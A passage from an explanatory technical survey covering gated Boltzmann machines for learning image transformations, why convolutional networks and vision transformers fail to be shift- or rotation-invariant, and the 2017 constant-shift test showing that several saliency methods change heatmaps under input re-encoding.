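The same weights also work in the other direction, so the model can apply the shift to a new image. With only the unit for a shift of 1 switched on and x replaced by (1, 0, 1, 0), each output pixel receives an input of 4 if its left neighbour in x is on. With an output bias of −2, the pixel's probability of being on is then 0.88, and otherwise 0.12. The most probable output is therefore (0, 1, 0, 1), the new image shifted by one place.

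These weights were chosen by hand. In a trained model, a pattern across many hidden units encodes the transformation, and a single unit rarely stands for one shift. This lets the model represent two transformations at once. When Memisevic and Hinton overlaid two dot patterns moving in different directions, they could read both directions from the hidden units. When the angle between the directions was small, the two merged into one, and when it was slightly larger, the model overestimated it. Both effects also occur in human vision.

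### Replacing the table of weights with filters

The 2007 model needs a weight for every combination of input pixel, output pixel and hidden unit, and this number grows roughly with the cube of the number of pixels. But real transformations do not move every pixel independently, so most of this freedom is unnecessary. The 2010 model builds each weight from three much smaller tables, A, B and C:

wᵢⱼₖ = Σ_f A_if B_jf C_kf

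The index f runs over the factors, whose number the designer chooses. Substituting this into the energy and regrouping the sums gives

−E(y, h; x) = Σ_f a_f(x) b_f(y) c_f(h) + Σₖ βₖ hₖ + Σⱼ γⱼ yⱼ

where a_f(x) = Σᵢ A_if xᵢ is the response of a filter applied to the first image, b_f(y) = Σⱼ B_jf yⱼ is the response of a filter applied to the second, and c_f(h) = Σₖ C_kf hₖ is a weighted sum of the hidden units. Each factor multiplies these three responses.

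Lee and Kim (2018), in *Background Subtraction Using the Factored 3-Way Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, used the model to separate moving objects from the background, with images of 13 by 13 pixels, 100 hidden units and 200 factors. The table compares the number of weights with and without factoring for that model, and for the same model with larger images:

| | 13 by 13 pixels | 40 by 40 pixels |
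|---|---|---|
| Full table | 169 × 169 × 100 = 2,856,100 | 1,600 × 1,600 × 100 = 256,000,000 |
| Factored | 200 × (169 + 169 + 100) = 87,600 | 200 × (1,600 + 1,600 + 100) = 660,000 |

For the small images, factoring divides the number of weights by about 33. Both versions also have 269 biases. The saving comes from restricting which products the model can form, since each filter response to x is multiplied by only one filter response to y. Memisevic points out that it does not come from compressing the images, and this model in fact has more factors than pixels.

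Inference and transfer work as before, but with filters:

p(hₖ = 1 | x, y) = σ(Σ_f C_kf a_f(x) b_f(y) + βₖ)

p(yⱼ = 1 | x, h) = σ(Σ_f B_jf a_f(x) c_f(h) + γⱼ)

To find the transformation between two images, the computer filters both, multiplies their responses factor by factor and adds up the products for each hidden unit. To apply the transformation to a new image, it filters that image, multiplies each response by the matching sum of hidden units and adds up the output filters, each weighted by its product.

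Training adjusts the three tables to make the real y as probable as possible given x, averaged over many pairs. The exact gradient requires an average over every possible second image, so Memisevic and Hinton used an approximation called contrastive divergence. The computer infers h from a real pair, reconstructs y from x and h, and infers h again from the reconstruction. For each weight, it computes a product from the real pair and again from the reconstruction, then changes the weight in proportion to the difference. For C_kf, this product is hₖ a_f(x) b_f(y). When the reconstructions match the real images, the difference is zero and the weights stop changing.

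### Filters learned from random dots

Memisevic and Hinton trained the model on pairs of images, from 8 by 8 to 40 by 40 pixels, with about 10% of the pixels switched on at random. The second image in each pair was a shifted, rotated or rescaled copy of the first. Random dots have no edges or shapes, so any structure in the filters had to come from the transformations.

Shifts produced Fourier waves. The two filters of a factor had the same frequency and orientation and differed only in phase, by about 90° in many pairs. Rotations produced circular and spiral patterns, a version of the Fourier transform that uses angle and distance from the centre. For changes of scale, the filters were mostly concentric shapes, larger or smaller in the second image than in the first. When the top and bottom halves of the image moved independently, each filter covered one half and was zero in the other.

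The model also learned from 28 by 28 pixel patches taken from neighbouring frames of television broadcasts. Most of the filters again became clean Fourier waves, because the most common change was a uniform shift of the whole patch. The University of Toronto's *Learning relational dictionaries*, which distributes code for the model, warns that training on shifted dots can easily take an hour.

To test transfer, Memisevic and Hinton used a model trained on 16-by-16-pixel images of rotated dots. They inferred a rotation from two pictures of a bar and applied it to faces and handwritten digits. The outputs were clear and rotated, although the training images contained no faces or digits.

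### Why the filters come in pairs

Memisevic's explanation starts from transformations that only reorder the pixels, such as a shift on a ring. These are examples of orthogonal transformations, which preserve the sum of an image's squared pixel values. An eigenvector of a transformation is a pattern that the transformation only multiplies by a number. For an orthogonal transformation, this number is generally complex and has absolute value 1, so multiplying by it is a rotation in the complex plane. The real and imaginary parts of a complex pattern are two ordinary filters, and their responses to an image are the coordinates of a point in that plane.

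On the ring of four pixels, the filters (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) form such a pair, a cosine and a sine wave that go around the ring once. The image (0, 3, 1, 0) gives the responses (−1, 3). Shifting it one place to the right gives (0, 0, 3, 1), with the responses (−3, −1). Both points lie √10 from the origin, and the second is the first turned by 90°. Shifting the image once more gives the responses (1, −3), another turn of 90°. The Fourier modulus from the previous section keeps the distance from the origin and discards the angle, but comparing the angles before and after a shift shows how far the image moved.

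All shifts of the ring share these filters and differ only in the angle, because shifts commute. A shift by 1 and then by 2 gives the same result as a shift by 2 and then by 1. Memisevic's proof supposes that AB = BA and that v is an eigenvector of B, so Bv = λv. Then B(Av) = A(Bv) = λ(Av), so Av is also an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue λ. If the only eigenvectors of B with eigenvalue λ are multiples of v, then Av is a multiple of v, and v is an eigenvector of A too. Rotations about one centre also commute, so they share a single set of circular filters. A rotation and a shift generally do not commute, so a model trained on both needs separate sets of filters.

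Products of filter responses can detect the angle. To test for a turn of 90°, we rotate the point for x by 90°, multiply each of its coordinates by the matching coordinate of the point for y, and add the two products. In the example this gives (−3)(−3) + (−1)(−1) = 10. The same test gives 0 when the actual turn is 0° or 180°, and −10 when it is 270°. Each factor computes one product, and a hidden unit adds them.

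One pair of filters is not always enough to identify a shift. The image (1, 0, 1, 0) gives the responses (0, 0), and a point at the origin has no angle. Memisevic compares this to the aperture problem in human vision, where the motion of an edge seen through a small hole is ambiguous. Dividing a near-zero response by its length would give an unreliable angle, so the hidden units instead add up evidence from many pairs, and pairs that barely respond contribute little. Some ambiguity remains with any set of filters, because shifting (1, 0, 1, 0) by one place or by three gives the same image.

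The explanation is exact only for orthogonal transformations that commute, which excludes rotating a photograph so that it loses its corners. Memisevic notes that experiments suggest some robustness when these conditions aren't met, but that nobody had measured it.

### Recognising objects by "mental rotation"

An estimated transformation can help compare two pictures. Memisevic and Hinton inferred the transformation from one picture to the other, used it to reconstruct the second picture from the first, and took the reconstruction error as the distance between them. They tested this on photographs of 40 people's faces. Each person had five training photographs, rotated at random by up to 90° either way, and five upright test photographs. Matching each test photograph to the closest training photograph, compared pixel by pixel, identified the right person 4.5% of the time, barely better than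 guessing. With the new distance, it identified the right person 36% of the time.

Susskind, Memisevic and colleagues later matched faces with a version that models both images jointly. *"Mental Rotation" by Optimizing Transforming Distance* (Ding and Taylor, 2014) was inspired by a 1971 experiment in which Shepard and Metzler asked people to decide whether two drawings showed the same object. People's reaction time grew in proportion to the angle between the two views, as if they were turning one of the objects in their minds.

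Ding and Taylor's method searches for hidden values h that make the transformed first image as similar as possible to the second. It runs 30 steps of gradient descent for each pair of images. A penalty discourages transformations to which the trained model assigns low probability, because otherwise the search could turn one person's face into another's. Another version transforms both images to match each other.

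They trained one model on pairs of photographs showing the same person with different expressions and another on pairs showing the same toy from different directions. The test image then took the label of the most similar stored images. These were the percentages of correct answers when comparing pixels:

| Test | Ordinary comparison | Ordinary, with generated extra images | One image transformed | Both transformed |
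|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, many people with a single stored photograph | 29.7 | 32.2 | 36.9 | 38.6 |
| Faces, at least two stored photographs of each tested person | 41.1 | 47.4 | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| Toys, model trained on turns of up to 40° | 78.4 | not tested | 83.0 | not tested |

The gain in the second row is large partly because the model had trained on different expressions of every person in the test, which made the task easier. For the toys, the gain was small because the stored photographs already showed each toy at 20° intervals. The method helped more when Ding and Taylor removed most of these photographs. A model trained on turns of any size did about as well with 1% of them as the ordinary comparison did with all of them.

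When a turn brings hidden parts of a toy into view, the model has to fill them in from what it learned about toys in general. Ding and Taylor suspected that it had trouble with large turns, and the model trained on turns of any size did reach only 80.7% with the full set of photographs. Comparing learned features instead of pixels also gave worse results on the toys than the ordinary comparison did.

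### Where the approach stopped

These models learned a usable code for transformations from examples alone, but only for small images. *Learning image transformations without training examples* (Pankov, 2011) reports that work on learned transformations typically used images of at most 40 by 40 pixels. Ding and Taylor used face images of 48 by 48 pixels and shrank the toy images to 32 by 32.

Training also requires pairs of images related by a transformation, which are easy to get from video but not from a collection of unrelated photographs. Pankov avoided this requirement by searching unordered 64-by-64-pixel images for pairs that could be connected by rearranging pixels. With 30,000 images of triangles, his method learned about fifty transformations, each a single fixed rearrangement. It cannot describe a change of size, because rearranging pixels keeps the number in each part of the picture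 the same.

The computation required for "mental rotation" grows with the number of comparisons. Comparing all 24,300 test photographs of toys with all 19,440 stored ones involves 472 million pairs, each requiring 30 steps of gradient descent. Fast approximate methods for finding similar images do not work because the distance depends on a separate search for each pair. Ding and Taylor considered the amount of computation the main concern. Inferring the transformation between two given images takes little computation by comparison, but it requires a second image, and a classifier normally gets only one.

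*Gated Networks*, a survey by Sigaud, Masson and colleagues (2015), reports that researchers had largely moved by then to gated autoencoders, which use the same products of filter responses without the probabilities. Applications included recognising activities in video and deciding from photographs whether two people are parent and child.

### Separating what from where in later networks

The hidden units of a Boltzmann machine represent a shift as a pattern of activity that a person cannot read directly. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011) instead made position an explicit output in *Transforming Auto-encoders*. Their network consists of capsules, small groups of units that each learn to recognise one part of an image. According to Vitalab's 2017 summary, *Transforming Auto encoders*, each capsule outputs its part's coordinates and the probability that the part is present, adds a given displacement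 to the coordinates, and draws the part in its new place. The network combines these drawings into the shifted image. Unlike the Boltzmann machine, it must therefore be given the size of each displacement during training.

In 2015, Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues introduced spatial transformer networks, which learn from ordinary class labels and need no image pairs or known displacements. A small network inside the classifier estimates a transformation from a single image and resamples the image to apply it, for instance to centre and straighten a digit. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), Sabour, Frosst and Hinton described capsules that each output a vector. Its length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as pose.

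The separation has also reached methods for interpreting networks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations in one layer of a trained network as a sum of a few features from a large learned collection, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. If turning the picture changes the activations, the autoencoder may need a separate feature for every orientation of the same object. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, assume instead that a turn changes the features and leaves their strengths alone:

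ψ(gx) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) ρ(g) Dᵢ

Here ψ(gx) are the activations for the image x after the transformation g, Dᵢ is a feature, zᵢ(x) is its strength, and ρ(g) is a matrix. Erdogan and Lucic train the autoencoder to give the same strengths for all orientations. Separately, they learn a matrix M that predicts how the activations change after a quarter turn, so M² predicts the effect of a half turn. They measured how much of the variation in the rotated images' activations M explains, compared with assuming that the activations stay the same:

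| Network and images | No change | Learned matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, simple shapes | 17.6% | 99.3% |
| Fully connected autoencoder, simple shapes | 66.8% | 99.8% |
| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Convolutional network, galaxies | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 77.7% | 88.3% |

These results are consistent with the 2020 finding that moving feature maps back into place does not restore the original maps. A matrix can move responses and also replace one filter's response with another's.

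Erdogan and Lucic then trained simple classifiers to predict known properties, such as a galaxy's type, from the autoencoders' outputs. Predictions were more accurate with equivariant autoencoders than with the other kinds tested, although the equivariant ones generally reproduced the activations less well on the galaxies and blood cells. Classifiers that used the network's original activations were often more accurate still. The experiments covered quarter turns and flips, which reorder the pixels exactly and can generate as many training pairs as needed.

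### Using the transformation to align heatmaps

A model that estimates the transformation between two images could also align their heatmaps. None of the works above did this; it is an inference from how the models work. The estimate would be useful for two frames of a video, where nobody knows exactly how the object moved, unlike in a test where the researcher chooses the shift. Memisevic describes how to turn the hidden units into a map of motion by finding, for each pixel of the first image, the position in the second to which it connects most strongly. Moving the first heatmap's scores along this map would put them where they should appear in the second image if the classifier still used the same evidence.

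A wrong estimate of the transformation would make a good heatmap look unstable. Such errors are more likely with repetitive textures, as in the ring image (1, 0, 1, 0), and with large rotations of an object. Even with perfect alignment, the comparison shows only whether two heatmaps agree, and both could still be unfaithful.

The classifier could also use the estimate, as a spatial transformer network does. The classifier g(x) = 2x₂ + 6x₄ from the first section used the bright pixel of (0, 3, 1, 0) and the faint pixel of the shifted image (0, 0, 3, 1). Suppose the computer first shifts every image until its brightest pixel comes first. Both images become (3, 1, 0, 0), and g gives 2 for both. Input times gradient is (0, 2, 0, 0), and undoing the shifts gives (0, 0, 2, 0) for the original and (0, 0, 0, 2) for the shifted image. Both heatmaps now correctly mark the faint pixel, which the classifier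 uses in both cases.

This works only when the estimate is reliable. The images (0, 3, 2.9, 0) and (0, 2.9, 3, 0) are nearly identical, but their brightest pixels are in different places. Shifting each image to put its brightest pixel first gives (3, 2.9, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 2.9). The output jumps from 5.8 to 17.4, and the heatmap moves from the third pixel to the second.

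## Why ordinary image classifiers are not invariant to shifts and poses

Images would not need to be aligned before classification if the classifier already ignored position. Real convolutional networks don't fully ignore it, though many people assume they do. In the 1980s, Fukushima claimed that moving a pattern does not change the final response of his neocognitron, a forerunner of today's networks. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss worked out when this claim holds and measured how far real networks fall short of it.

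A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so if the image wraps around at its edges, shifting the image shifts the feature map. The sum of the map over all positions then stays the same under any shift. A network built only from such steps would be exactly invariant to shifts, even for images unlike anything in its training data.

### Skipping pixels

Real networks also shrink their feature maps, usually by keeping only every second value in each direction. This step, called subsampling, breaks the invariance. Here is a feature map on a ring of four positions:

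| | Before the shift | After a shift of one |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| First and third values | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Their sum | 0 | 2 |

In general, exact equivariance holds only for shifts by a multiple of the network's total subsampling factor. Azulay and Weiss put this factor at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts qualifies.

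In signal processing, this problem is called aliasing. It also makes wheels in films appear to spin backwards, because the camera takes too few pictures per turn. Capturing a wave takes at least two samples per cycle. The map (0, 1, 0, 1) completes a cycle every two positions, so keeping every second value leaves only one sample per cycle.

Azulay and Weiss prove that if a feature map contains no frequencies too high for the subsampled grid, the sum of the values left after subsampling is the same after any shift. This favours filters with broad responses. A filter that responds to a wheel only when the wheel is exactly centred produces a sharp spike, which subsampling can miss.

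### One-pixel shifts in 2018

To find out how much this matters, Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They made two versions of each photograph that differed by one pixel, using four procedures:

- They cropped a random square, enlarged or shrank it to the network's input size, and moved the square by one pixel diagonally.
- They shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
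- They did the same but filled the background with colours blended from the photograph.
- They kept the photograph in place and changed its size by one pixel, for instance from 100 to 101.

People could not see the difference between the two versions, but the network's top label changed in up to about 30% of cases. These are the percentages for two of the procedures. Keras and PyTorch are software packages that supply their own trained copies of the networks:

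| Network | Cropped square | Black background |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Keras | 5 | 11 |
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2 | 18 |
| ResNet50, Keras | 14 | 29 |
| ResNet50, PyTorch | 6.1 | 20 |
| DenseNet121, PyTorch | 6.8 | 19 |

A small photograph in a black frame is unlike most training images, which may explain part of the higher rates. The cropped squares are a fairer test because they imitate how these networks were trained, and their labels still changed in 5% to 14% of cases. The probability of the original top label moved by 2.7 to 5.8 percentage points on average for these squares, so near-ties between two labels don't explain the changes.

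Azulay and Weiss also trained simple classifiers on features from intermediate layers. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label less than 5% of the time. The rate rose with depth, as expected if each subsampling step further reduces shift invariance.

Azulay and Weiss argue that training on randomly placed crops teaches networks to ignore small shifts only in images similar to those in the training set. People tend to frame their photographs in certain ways, so a network can remain sensitive to shifts in images that are framed differently.

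### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Early networks did something similar by averaging neighbouring values, but later designs mostly switched to max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, because it gave better accuracy. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) combines blurring with max-pooling. Max-pooling is equivalent to taking the window's maximum at every position and then subsampling. Only the subsampling breaks equivariance, so Zhang blurs just before it.

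Zhang's example is the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1), with windows of two values:

| | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Sum | 2 | 4 |
| Max-pooling with blur | (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) | (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) |
| Sum | 3 | 3 |

The blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Half of every original value therefore ends up in the positions that subsampling keeps, so the kept values have the same sum for either placement of the grid.

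Zhang examined a version of VGG trained on CIFAR-10, using shifts that wrap around the edges. The feature maps were exactly equivariant until the first subsampling step. After that, this held only for shifts by multiples of 2 pixels, then 4, doubling with each step. After five steps the multiple was 32 pixels, the full width of the images, so exact equivariance no longer held for any shift that changed the image. Blurring greatly reduced the deviations.

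Zhang measured how often a network gave the same label to two shifted crops of one ImageNet photograph. For ResNet-50, this rate rose by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points with three increasingly strong blurs. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. Blurring also improved accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

Azulay and Weiss consider blurring a partial solution at best, and the example above shows one reason. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.75 from every value and then, as in most networks, sets negative results to zero. Then (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) becomes (0, 0.25, 0, 0.25), while the four values of 0.75 become zero. The sums, which were equal, are now 0.5 and 0.

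*Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) addresses this by also replacing the usual non-linear function with polynomials. The usual function cuts off negative values, which creates a sharp corner containing arbitrarily high frequencies. Squaring a wave at most doubles its frequency, so a designer can leave room for the result.

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) instead uses the feature map's values to choose which ones to keep. From (0, 1, 0, 1), the network could keep (0, 0) or (1, 1). It always picks the candidate with the larger overall size, so it keeps (1, 1) both before and after the shift. Michaeli and colleagues point out that this guarantees invariance only to whole-pixel shifts that wrap around the edges. Objects in front of a camera rarely move by a whole number of pixels.

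### Borders and final layers

Unlike the ring, photographs have edges. Convolutional layers usually surround the image with zeros so that filters can cover the outermost pixels, and these zeros carry information about position. For example, consider a filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. On a ring, the uniform row (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (0, 0, 0, 0). With a zero to the left of the row, it gives (1, 0, 0, 0), where the 1 marks the left edge.

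Later layers can combine this mark with an object's features and respond only when the object is a certain distance from the edge. Motyka (2022), in *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, cites earlier work showing that networks can learn filters that exploit borders. Both Zhang and *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* therefore ran tests with images and filters that wrap around, so that only subsampling could cause a failure.

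The final layer can also depend on position. ResNet50 averages each of its last feature maps over all positions, but older networks such as VGG16 flatten the maps into one long list and learn a separate weight for each entry, so a feature can count for more on the left than on the right. The classifier g(x) = 2x₂ + 6x₄ from the first section also gives different positions different weights.

But flattening is probably not the main cause of the one-pixel failures. VGG16 was about as stable as ResNet50 in the PyTorch versions and more stable in the Keras versions. Azulay and Weiss observed that VGG16's deep feature maps were blurrier and moved with the object, while two newer networks had sharper maps that did not move with it.

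### Patches and position codes

Vision transformers have the same problem. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explains that a standard transformer cuts the image into patches by moving a patch-wide filter one full patch at a time. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, this subsamples the image by a factor of 16.

On the ring of four pixels, with patches of two, the image (0, 3, 1, 0) is split into the patches (0, 3) and (1, 0). Shifting the image by one pixel gives (0, 0) and (3, 1), which are both new patches. Shifting it by two pixels only swaps the original patches. Attention by itself would handle this swap well, because swapping its inputs swaps its outputs.

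But transformers also mark where each patch lies by adding a position code, a learned list of numbers for each place in the grid. After the swap, (1, 0) carries the code for the first place instead of the second, so the network can process it differently. With 16-pixel patches, only one in 256 shifts lines up with the grid, and the position codes break equivariance even for those.

Some transformers, such as Swin, encode the offset between two patches instead of their absolute positions. Moving both patches together leaves this offset unchanged, but rotating the image changes it, because a patch that was to the right of another may now be below it.

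### Accuracy under larger changes in 2026

The experiments so far concern tiny shifts and networks from 2018 or earlier. In July 2026, Jiao and colleagues published a preprint that includes the ImageNet accuracy of two convolutional networks under larger changes. These are the figures before they applied their own training method, in per cent:

| Network | Unchanged | Cropped | Rotated | Corners moved | Shrunk |
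|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.34 | 72.58 | 67.65 | 77.82 | 75.82 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.75 | 78.07 | 75.38 | 80.04 | 78.89 |

The rotations, of 15°, 30° and 45° in either direction, did the most harm. ResNet-50 lost 12.7 points, and the more recent ConvNeXt-B lost 8.4. Newer networks may be less sensitive to rotation, but two networks are too few to establish a trend.

Both a lack of invariance and missing image content contribute to the losses. Jiao and colleagues simulated shifts by resizing each photograph so that its shorter side was 336 pixels and cutting out 224-pixel squares. Each square spans only two thirds of that side, so part of the object may be missing. The rotated photographs also lose their corners.

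### Building rotation into the network

A group-equivariant network handles rotation by design. Cohen and Welling introduced the convolutional version in 2016. It applies each filter in several orientations, usually four, and keeps the four responses in order. Take a 2 by 2 image with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and a filter that picks out the top left pixel. Its four rotated copies pick out the corners in clockwise order:

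| | Upright image | Image turned clockwise by 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1 2 / 3 4 | 3 1 / 4 2 |
| One filter | 1 | 3 |
| Four rotated copies | (1, 2, 4, 3) | (3, 1, 2, 4) |

Rotating the image by 90 degrees changes the output of a single filter, but four copies of the filter, set at 90-degree intervals, produce the same numbers, moved along by one place. Later layers share weights in a pattern that preserves this order, and averaging over positions and orientations at the end makes the prediction invariant.

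Motyka shows that a convolutional layer is equivariant to a quarter turn if each filter looks the same after the turn, or if the layer contains rotated copies of its filters. An ordinary network could learn such filters from data, but training starts from random weights and is very unlikely to produce exact copies. Motyka also found that rewarding equivariance in the training objective did not make the early and middle layers more equivariant.

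Fu and colleagues extend the approach to transformers. Their network cuts the image into patches with rotated copies of one filter, and it gives the same position code to grid positions that a quarter turn maps onto one another. For example, all four corners of a 4 by 4 grid share a code, and the 16 positions need only 4 codes. They prove that the network is exactly equivariant to quarter turns and reflections. The largest version also improved ImageNet accuracy from 77.18% to 80.28% with fewer than half the parameters. The proof does not cover shifts, for which the patch grid is still an obstacle.

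*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does the same for Mamba, a type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time and updates a stored state after each. The order of the items affects the result. For example, if the stored state is a number that starts at 0, and each step halves it and adds the next item, the sequence (0, 3, 1) ends at 2.5, while the reversed sequence (1, 3, 0) ends at 1.75.

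VMamba, a version of Mamba for images, processes the patches along four paths, with separate weights for each path. Rotating the image changes the patch sequences and which weights process them. Zhao and colleagues chose four paths that are rotated copies of one another and made them share weights. They then measured the equivariance error, which is the normalised squared difference between the output for a rotated image and the output that exact equivariance would give, and is 0 when the two match exactly.

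These are their results for the smallest networks on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The last four columns give accuracy in per cent:

| Network and rotations used in training | Error | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba, none | 0.4501 | 87.96 | 76.44 | 74.86 | 76.84 |
| VMamba, up to 30° | 0.4404 | 87.80 | 77.82 | 75.72 | 76.96 |
| VMamba, up to 180° | 0.1791 | 86.50 | 85.34 | 85.18 | 85.00 |
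| Equivariant version, up to 30° | 0.0003 | 88.58 | 88.58 | 88.58 | 88.58 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining error of 0.0003 to rounding. Training VMamba on images turned by any angle recovered most of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on upright images by about 1.5 points. The equivariant version avoids this loss and has a third of the parameters, but it runs about 1.2 times slower and its guarantee covers only quarter turns.

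How much rotation lowers an ordinary network's performance also depends on its training images. Zhao and colleagues trained VMamba to label every pixel of an image. When they rotated the test images, its score fell from 40.15 to 15.98 on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, but only from 53.24 to 53.15 on aerial photographs of Potsdam. Aerial photographs have no natural upright position, unlike everyday scenes, which have the sky at the top. This fits Azulay and Weiss's argument that networks learn invariance only for the kinds of images in their training data.

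### Unfamiliar poses

No symmetry group describes what happens when a solid object turns and shows another side, so these designs offer no guarantee for such turns. In one of Azulay and Weiss's examples, a barely visible change in an otter's posture sharply lowered the network's score for the correct label. *Strike (with) a Pose (2018)* studied larger pose changes with rendered objects and concluded that strange poses of familiar objects easily fool neural networks.

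More recently, Jiao and colleagues reported that a standard vision transformer, ViT-B, reaches 81.44% accuracy on ImageNet but only 36.13% on ObjectNet. ObjectNet's photographs vary the background and appearance of objects as well as their pose, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from pose.

### What a faithful heatmap should show

Subsampling can make a classifier switch to other evidence without changing its output. Suppose a classifier adds up the second and fourth pixels of the ring and ignores the rest. The object is a pair of bright pixels:

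| | Before the shift | After a shift of one |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Input times gradient | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Input times gradient, with blur | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) |

Without the blur, the classifier uses the left half of the object before the shift and the right half afterwards, so a faithful heatmap must change too, as with g in the first section. Making the heatmap stable here required changing the classifier. With Zhang's blur, every pixel has a weight of one half, and the correct heatmap moves with the object.

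Real networks may switch evidence in the same way. Most labels in the cropped-square test survived the one-pixel shift, but Azulay and Weiss, and separately Zhang, found that the features inside ordinary networks did not simply move with the image. So when a heatmap for such a network fails to follow a shift, the network itself is a plausible cause.

The experiments described here don't show how heatmaps behave when an object turns in three dimensions. Azulay and Weiss measured predictions and features, not heatmaps. Jiao and colleagues show heatmaps for what they call different perspectives, but they made the perspectives by moving the four corners of a flat photograph, which doesn't reveal any hidden side of the object. To compare the parts visible in both views, as the first section suggested, researchers would need images of the same object from many known angles and a heatmap for each.

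## The constant-shift test of 2017

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compares heatmaps from two networks that differ only in how they process the pixel values, so any difference between the heatmaps comes from the attribution method rather than the network. In one example, the heatmap for a handwritten digit shows a cat.

The "shift" in the 2017 test is a constant added to the pixel values, and nothing in the picture moves. The amount added can differ from pixel to pixel, as long as it is the same for every image. Moving the ring (0, 3, 1, 0) one place to the right gives (0, 0, 3, 1), while adding 1 to every pixel gives (1, 4, 2, 1). The two kinds of shift are easy to confuse, and *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) discusses both under the heading of input invariance.

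Constant shifts are a routine part of preparing data. For the same pictures, one program may store grey levels as numbers from 0 to 1 and another as numbers from −1 to 0.

### Two networks that compute the same thing

Take a linear classifier f₁(x) = w·x + b, where w·x multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results. Add a constant m to every image, and subtract w·m from the bias to make up for it:

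f₂(x + m) = w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b = f₁(x)

The gradient is w in both cases. Input times gradient is wᵢxᵢ for the first classifier and wᵢ(xᵢ + mᵢ) for the second, so each pixel's score changes by wᵢmᵢ. Here is an example with m = (1, 1, 1, 1):

| | Original | After adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (0, 3, 1, 0) | (1, 4, 2, 1) |
| Weights, which are also the gradient | (2, 2, −1, 1) | (2, 2, −1, 1) |
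| Bias | 0 | −4 |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Input times gradient | (0, 6, −1, 0) | (2, 8, −2, 1) |

The first and last pixels are empty in the original and get no credit. After the shift they get 2 and 1, although the classifier gives the same output as before.

The same correction works for a deep network. Each unit in the first layer subtracts its own w·m from its bias, so every later layer receives the same inputs as before.

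### Results on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues trained a fully connected network, with three layers of 1,024 units, on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They built the second network by adjusting the biases to offset the shift m = −1, so that it takes pixel values from −1 to 0. Both networks reach 98.3% accuracy.

The gradient and guided backpropagation each gave the same heatmaps for both networks. So did PatternNet, which sends a signal back through patterns estimated from the data. None of these methods multiplies by the pixel values.

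Input times gradient failed the test. In the new encoding, the black background is −1 and a fully white stroke is 0, so the strokes score zero and only the background and the grey edges can have nonzero scores.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also failed, because it divides relevance in proportion to weight times input. In the example above, its simplest version splits the output of 5 into (0, 6, −1, 0) before the shift and about (1.1, 4.4, −1.1, 0.6) after it.

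The integrated gradients heatmap changed when the baseline was all zeros, but stayed the same with a "black" baseline, which Kindermans and colleagues defined as the lowest pixel value in the dataset. That value falls from 0 to −1 along with the data.

They broke the black baseline too, by adding a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform value. If m = (0, 1, 0, 1) in the example, the image becomes (0, 4, 1, 1) but the lowest value is still 0. Integrated gradients then give (0, 8, −1, 1) instead of (0, 6, −1, 0). These are the results for the methods that divide the output among the pixels:

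| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | changed | changed | changed |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | changed | changed | changed |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | same | changed | changed |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | changed | changed | changed |
| PatternAttribution | same | same | same |

SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image, passed or failed along with the method it averaged.

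Nielsen and colleagues list Grad-CAM among the methods that pass. It passes because it uses only the last convolutional feature maps and their gradients, which are the same in a correctly adjusted network. By the same reasoning, occlusion passes only if the covering patch has the same meaning in both encodings, which a patch of zeros does not, since it is black in one and white in the other.

### How a digit's heatmap came to show a cat

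For input times gradient, anyone who controls the encoding can choose the heatmap in advance. Let s be the desired heatmap for one particular image x. The required shift, worked out pixel by pixel, is

m = s / gradient − x

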